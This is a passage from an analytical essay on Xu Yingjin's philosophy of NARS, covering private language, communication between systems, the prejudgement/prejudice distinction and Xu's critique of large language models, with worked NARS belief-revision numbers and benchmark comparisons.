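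Mensch's view suits NARS, which forms expectations and revises them as events unfold. But if Yang is right, even a NARS with a camera would fall short, because a stream of images isn't the experience of a living body. This is the dispute with Searle again, in Husserl's terms. Xu and Wang can leave it unsettled and still take from Husserl the idea that a system always grasps an object in a particular way, which depends on its earlier experience.

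### The case for a private language

If earlier experience shapes meaning, two systems with different histories should differ in what they mean by the same word. Xu (2020), in *通用人工智能需要在私人语言的层面上进行知识表征吗* ("Does AGI need to represent knowledge at the level of a private language?"), makes this a requirement for general intelligence. He draws on Ōmori Shōzō, a twentieth-century Japanese philosopher whom he describes as having a Husserlian core and a Wittgensteinian vocabulary. The argument assumes inferentialism, on which the meaning of a symbol lies in its inferential links to other symbols, and runs roughly as follows:

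1. Any two systems represent the same symbol somewhat differently.
2. The first system's set of links for that symbol therefore has a part, however small, that the second does not share.
3. So no other system can completely understand what the symbol means to the first.

Xu supports the first step with a "principle of locality" and a "principle of historicity", and names NARS as a way to put the idea into practice. To see why, suppose one NARS links "bird" to "animal", "fly" and "magpie", and another links it to "animal", "fly" and "penguin". The two systems share two links and differ in the third.

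But "any two systems" is too strong for software. An engineer could copy the whole memory of one NARS into another machine, and the two would then have every link in common. Their links would diverge only once their inputs or random choices differed. Someone could also inspect the first system's memory and find the link to "magpie". Others happen not to share the private part of the meaning, but the argument doesn't show that they couldn't.

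This matters for the conflict with Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) attacks a more extreme idea, a language that nobody else could understand because its words refer to sensations only the speaker can know. The speaker writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. But if the only check on whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's is that it seems the same, there is no difference between using "S" correctly and seeming to. Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no meaning. He adds that checking one memory against another doesn't help, and compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that a report in it is true.

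Xu says that his position conflicts with this argument and draws on Ōmori to oppose it, but the conflict is mostly avoidable on the definition he gives. Another system could learn the link between "bird" and "magpie", which isn't a sensation hidden from everyone else. Xu made a similar point in the 2012 paper when he denied that the terms of NARS form a private language, because they come from public languages and don't refer to private objects. He also presented the *Shuowen Jiezi* as a public standard, needed because readers' own interpretations of characters had diverged. The two papers are compatible only if "private" means "not fully shared" in 2020 and "closed to others in principle" in 2012.

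Wittgenstein's argument still has some force against a term that a system invents and never uses with anyone else. Evidence tags stop NARS from counting the same input twice, a mistake Wittgenstein compares to buying a second copy of a newspaper to check the first, but they can't show that the system applied the term correctly the first time. The best reply is that such a term can be tested through prediction. If a robot labels some internal state "S" and learns that its battery usually fails soon afterwards, a battery that keeps working is evidence against either the label or the rule. Wittgenstein considers a similar case, in which a sensation turns out to go with a rise in blood pressure. The word then has a use, but other people can check that use with an instrument, so the reply works only if the term isn't private in the strong sense.

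### How such systems could communicate

Wang argues that two systems can understand each other through overlapping experience, even if, under the weaker sort of privacy, they don't mean quite the same thing by "bird". When they use a term with each other, he says, they gain experience in common, and each gradually learns how the other uses it. The term becomes "objective" in the limited sense that it reflects common usage more than one system's habits. No two people have identical concepts either, and people misunderstand each other all the time.

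Overlap in meaning is hard to confirm. Two systems may both link "bird" to "animal", but "animal" has a somewhat different meaning in each. If we look for overlap in "animal" to confirm the overlap in "bird", we only move the problem to further terms. A shared spelling doesn't guarantee a shared meaning, and on Xu's own principle the meanings never match completely.

Xu and Wang can stop this regress by appealing to what the systems share before any comparison of meanings. Both have the same built-in inheritance relation and the same rules, and they can receive the same sentences or observe the same objects. Suppose one cleaning robot calls a floor "clean" once it has been mopped, and another only once it is dry. They agree about most floors. When the first reports that a wet floor is clean and the second disputes it, both can examine the floor and learn what the other's word covers. They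 can do this without a complete match in meaning, as long as some case reveals the difference. Until then, two systems may agree on every sentence they exchange and still be prepared to act differently.

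## Prejudice and alignment: the case against large language models

Xu supports NARS and has long criticized statistical language software. Xu and Chen submitted their 2022 paper in January 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, and made four complaints about the language programs of the time. Large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, have since made several of these complaints outdated.

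One of Xu and Chen's complaints was that every task had its own tool. Google Translate translated, Amazon Comprehend extracted information from documents, and other programs recognised speech or held conversations. Xu and Chen thought these tools were unlikely to be merged, because rival companies owned them and built them on different principles. Merging them proved unnecessary, because a single language model can translate a text, summarise it and answer questions about it. Lou Tingjian, a historian at Tsinghua University, says that DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and similar systems offer the humanities text mining, image recognition, comparison across languages and step-by-step reasoning, among other things.

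Xu and Chen also complained that language software had no connection with reasoning. The computer scientist Hector Levesque devised a question that tests this, "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" Encyclopedias don't cover it, so an answer has to combine facts about crocodiles with facts about the race. The philosophers Xu Chao and Zhou Beihai (2025) report in *符号主义与联结主义* ("Symbolism and connectionism") that ChatGPT gives a sensible answer, while existing databases of common sense lack the facts to support one. They conclude that neural networks now outperform symbolic methods on all commonsense reasoning tasks.

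Xu and Chen's complaint about dependence on human text is still partly right. They compare statistical software to the moon, which only reflects the sun's light, and doubt that such software could work without the internet. Language models still learn mostly from text that people wrote, but once trained, a model such as DeepSeek can run on a user's own machine without an internet connection. People also learn language from other people, so this dependence doesn't show that a system lacks linguistic intelligence.

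The remaining complaint was that such software handled metaphor, irony and puns badly, along with languages that have little text online. Xu later found a counterexample on metaphor. The novelist Liu Qing describes village girls outside a shop as a 簇, a word for a tight cluster of things. In February 2025 DeepSeek explained that the word originally described bamboo growing in clumps, and that it gives the girls the freshness of living plants. Xu thought the answer worthy of a language expert. Rare languages are still harder, but in 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar of Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model learned to translate into it about as well as a person using the same material.

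### Prejudgement and prejudice

By 2025 Xu's main objection to language models was that they can't be aligned, that is, made to act as people intend and in keeping with their values. *“人机对齐问题”对DeepSeek提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge that the alignment problem poses to DeepSeek", Xu 2025) starts from the fact that people disagree about values, so it is unclear whose values a model should follow. Xu names two policies after ancient Chinese dynasties. Under the decentralised "Zhou" policy, DeepSeek lets users download the model and retrain it to suit local values, but they can also remove its safeguards. Under the centralised "Qin" policy, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT closed and applies one standard to everybody, which suppresses cultural differences.

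Xu wants a system that preserves those differences and still rejects extreme and harmful ideas. To this end, he distinguishes a prejudgement (前见) from a prejudice (偏见). A prejudgement is a quick classification that a finite mind needs in order to deal with unfamiliar things. It becomes a prejudice if its holder keeps it despite striking counterexamples.

The distinction draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that prior assumptions make understanding possible as long as experience can correct them. Xu also cites evidence that crude classifications can work well. In his account of a study by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, German students ranked American cities by size better than American students did, with little to go on but how well known each city was. The idea is close to Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, since a mind with unlimited time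 and information wouldn't need shortcuts.

An advantage of the definition is that it concerns how someone holds a belief, not whether they use forbidden words. It is less useful when people disagree about values rather than facts. Xu's list of harmful ideas includes separatism and subversion, which are political aims. People can hold such an aim without ignoring any counterexample, because an aim isn't a prediction.

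One of Xu's tests has the same difficulty. In March 2025 he posed as an unmarried woman with a good income, her own home and a love of dogs and music, and asked DeepSeek whether to marry soon, as her parents wished. DeepSeek replied that her present life was right for her if she woke up looking forward to the day. Xu objected that this was a liberal answer that left out the duty to raise children, which matters in Confucian ethics. Observing married and single people would not settle who is right, so a system could revise its factual beliefs perfectly and still be unable to determine which of these values to follow.

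### Behaviourism and functionalism

Xu traces the failings of language models to behaviourism, the view that a mind should be studied only through its inputs and outputs. Behaviourists trained a rat to press a lever by rewarding it with food. Engineers train a neural network with an algorithm that compares each output with the desired one and adjusts the network's connections to reduce the difference. Xu regards this as the same method in digital form.

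In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued against behaviourism that one stimulus can prompt endlessly varied responses, which depend on what a person already knows. Xu illustrates this with the calligraphy of the Song emperor Huizong. An expert who sees a piece in Huizong's style may suspect that it is by Zhangzong, a later emperor who imitated him. A language model could make the same suggestion if its training text linked the two names often enough, but Xu argues that a person can make the connection from very few examples.

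Xu also argues that training on internet text removes information about who said something and in what setting. People give more weight to a source they trust, so a few reports can change their minds. In the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, for example, the warrior Zhang Fei looks down on the strategist Zhuge Liang until a single battle proves him wrong. The trusted source may be a father in one community and a teacher in another, and Xu sees this variation as part of cultural diversity.

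His remedy is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. He concludes that designers should give up language models and build systems from distinct parts that work together, including a memory that records the system's own history.

This conclusion doesn't follow from functionalism. How a system acquired its inner states doesn't determine what role they play, so a functionalist could accept that a trained network has beliefs if its states play the right role. Researchers also don't treat networks only as black boxes. Xu Chao and Zhou mention OpenAI's attempt to explain individual neurons in an early language model, though it produced reliable explanations for very few. And NARS is not opposed to behaviourist psychology. Johansson (2019), in *Arbitrarily Applicable Relational Responding in NARS*, uses NARS to reproduce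 patterns of learning described by a behavioural theory of language.

The point about sources is stronger, because pre-training does blend the words of millions of people. A user can restore some of the lost context by specifying who made each statement. But the model may still give those people's statements too much or too little weight, and it has no record of past dealings with them unless someone supplies one.

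Xu's positive proposal starts from an architecture by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. It has six modules, for perception, predicting the world, evaluating actions, planning, short-term memory and overall control. The prediction module learns to fill in hidden parts of a scene in rough outline, which Xu likens to Husserl's point that we expect a house to have a back. He thinks this works at too low a level to correct prejudices, which involve abstract categories such as race. He therefore proposes adding NARS for abstract reasoning, but doesn't explain how the prediction module's output would become NARS statements.

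Interest in alternatives to language models has grown in China since then. Huanqiu's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expects the field to move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world. The Caixin commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that language models are reaching their limits. The academy's forecast supports the half of Xu's proposal that draws on LeCun more than the half that relies on NARS.

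### Xu's evidence

Xu's main evidence about culture is a few conversations of his own, which can show that a failure happens but not how often. When he told ChatGPT that 簇 conveyed how close the village girls were to each other, it replied that cultures differ over personal space. This missed the point, and he blames a general ban on cultural bias. DeepSeek gave a better answer, but that was in 2025, and Xu had already reported on ChatGPT's handling of such words in a 2023 book. The difference may reflect two years of progress more than culture or rules. DeepSeek did worse in another test, where it continued a story set in the late Han dynasty by making villains of a vulnerable group and dropped the idea only when Xu objected. ChatGPT avoided it at the first attempt.

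As evidence of prejudice, Xu cites a study of image captioning by Kankan Zhou and colleagues at Singapore Management University. He says it found that most models of this type could not correct a stereotype when a new picture contradicted it. The 2022 study tested vision-language models of that time, so it can't support a claim about the models of 2025 or 2026.

Xu also relies on a press report from February 2024 that ChatGPT could process only about 4,000 characters at a time, and concludes that it couldn't read a long novel and still remember the first hundred pages. That limit was out of date when he published it. DeepSeek-V3 was designed in 2024 to handle 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which accepts about a million, enough for a very long novel. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, written for the brokerage Guosen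 Securities, that two other Chinese developers, Kimi and MiniMax, have specialised in very long texts. Xu's objection still holds in that reading a text doesn't change the model itself, so recalling the text a week later requires notes or some other store outside the network.

### The courier example in numbers

Xu gives the example of a system with the prejudgement that couriers are usually in a hurry. If it sees a picture of a courier politely handing over a parcel, he wants it to describe what is in the picture. Xu argues that NARS suits this task because it has rules for correcting beliefs and allows many degrees between full belief and full disbelief. He describes counterexamples as changing a belief's confidence, but in NARS they lower its frequency and raise its confidence.

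Xu gives no figures, so this illustration applies the NARS formulas to hypothetical numbers. Suppose that "couriers are hurried" rests on ten cases, nine of them positive. One contrary observation can add at most one unit of evidence, because of the limit on induction. If someone instead tells the system that couriers are not hurried, with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.9, that testimony counts as nine units.

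| Evidence | w+ | w | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| With one contrary observation | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| With contrary testimony instead | 9 | 19 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

One polite courier barely changes the general belief, which is right if most couriers do hurry. Xu's example concerns the belief about the courier in the picture, which NARS handles well. If the system is told with a confidence of 0.9 that the man is a courier, it deduces that he is hurried with a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.74, equivalent to only 2.8 units of evidence. A direct observation that he is not hurried, entered with a confidence of 0.9, outweighs this and lowers the frequency to 0.21. The system can therefore keep its prejudgement about couriers without imposing it on this one.

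Testimony is more troublesome because its effect depends on where its confidence value comes from. In Johansson's examples, facts entered without a value have a confidence of 0.90, whereas a general rule that NARS derives from a single example has only 0.22. By the same formula, these correspond to 9 and about 0.3 units of evidence, so a bare assertion counts about thirty times as much as the derived rule. That assertion may itself be a prejudice. If a trusted source says that couriers are dishonest, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the system needs nine honest couriers to bring the frequency down to one half. The same would apply to Xu's example of a trusted father if the father were a bigot.

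NARS could in principle learn which sources are reliable and set the confidence of their statements accordingly. Xu doesn't explain how, and this is the hard part of his proposal. Revision lets a few counterexamples overturn a general belief only if something else has already given them great weight.

### Chips and computing power

Xu also makes a practical argument. He thinks it unwise for China to compete on quantities of computing and data, because Western governments restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT, which lacks the ability to build knowledge graphs"), Xu (2023) recommends NARS partly because it runs on ordinary computers. He says training ChatGPT, by contrast, took more than 10,000 graphics processors and 570 terabytes of text. The terabyte figure appears to be a slip, since Xu Chao and Zhou give 570 gigabytes for GPT-3.

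A shortage of chips is a good reason to fund several approaches, but a cheap system can replace language models only if it can do the same work. Chinese companies have also responded to the shortage by making language models cheaper to run. Zhang and Chen say that DeepSeek and others have compensated for limited computing power with lighter designs. They report that by 7 April 2026, Chinese models had seen more use than American ones for five weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Heavy use may partly reflect low prices, but it shows that limited access to chips hasn't shut Chinese companies out of the market. Xu acknowledges DeepSeek's savings but replies with a philosophical objection, that its basic principle is still behaviourist.

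### What NARS and language models have achieved

The best figures for NARS come from speech recognition. Xu's 2023 article cites NUTS, a program by Dwane van der Sluis that uses NARS to identify spoken words. It reached 64% accuracy with 105 training samples, while a deep-learning system reached 93% with 84,843. NUTS used about 1/800 as many samples but made about five times as many errors. *NUTS, NARS, and Speech* (van der Sluis, 2024) also reports that with two training examples it performs about as well on single words as Whisper Tiny, the smallest of OpenAI's Whisper speech models. These results are good evidence that NARS can learn from little data. Xu suggests that it could have a similar advantage over language models, but recognising single words is a much narrower task than conversation.

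Other results are harder to assess. NARS worked alongside other techniques in the driver-warning and smart-city applications on Wang's list, which were projects with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Cisco. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) credits NARS with working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, and with learning the English passive.

Johansson's experiments also exposed a weakness in NARS. He gave it the rule that if A is more than B and B is more than C, then A is more than C. NARS applied the rule to one set of terms, with a confidence of only 0.05, but typically failed when he added a second set. He attributes the failure to the control mechanism, since the logic itself allows the inference. He used the 2019 version, but one would expect this kind of failure if the system's priorities don't bring the right premises together in time.

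*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) offers a more recent test set of 1,000 reasoning problems, the hardest of which take up to nine steps. Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that NARS answered correctly, so the set can't be used to measure how often NARS succeeds. An answer counts as true if its frequency is at least 0.50, false if it is at most 0.05, and uncertain otherwise. The scoring is generous in also counting a missing answer as uncertain, since a program that found no answer in time would be marked correct on a problem whose correct answer was "uncertain".

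Language models have a far stronger record on everyday reasoning, although Xu Chao and Zhou's comparison doesn't test NARS directly. Their main symbolic example is Cyc, a hand-built collection of about 24.5 million facts and rules that reasons by deduction. Unlike Cyc, NARS handles uncertainty and has a method for choosing premises. But it shares another problem they identify, the difficulty of translating ordinary language into a formal notation.

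Xu acknowledges that language models are useful. His 2023 article describes a biologist who asked ChatGPT how to extend a program for predicting protein structures to RNA, and got suggestions much like those of his own team. It also says that ChatGPT can write working code if an expert specifies the task and checks the result. Three of the article's four recommendations for Chinese AI concern better language models, and the last proposes NARS as an additional route. The 2025 paper goes much further and calls for general AI to abandon language models.

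The best reply on Xu's behalf is that NARS is easier to correct after training than a language model. As Xu Chao and Zhou concede, a language model's weights are fixed after training, and changing what it knows means training it again. A user can correct it within a conversation, but this doesn't alter the network, and it is hard to find out which training texts led to a mistaken belief. NARS can learn from a single case, store the result and revise it later. An engineer can read the frequency and confidence of each belief and, within the limits of the evidence tags, trace the inputs behind it. This is a considerable advantage for a system that has to show why it stopped believing something about a group of people.

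It is also an argument for using the two together. Gabriel and Wang propose that a language model translate English into formal statements from which NARS then reasons. The translation can introduce errors of its own. Their converter turns "if A, then B or C" into two separate rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", and they acknowledge that this strengthens the original. Given the sentence "a courier who doesn't stop to talk is either hurried or shy", NARS would receive the rules that such a courier is hurried and that such a courier is shy, and would have to unlearn two generalisations that weren't in the original sentence.
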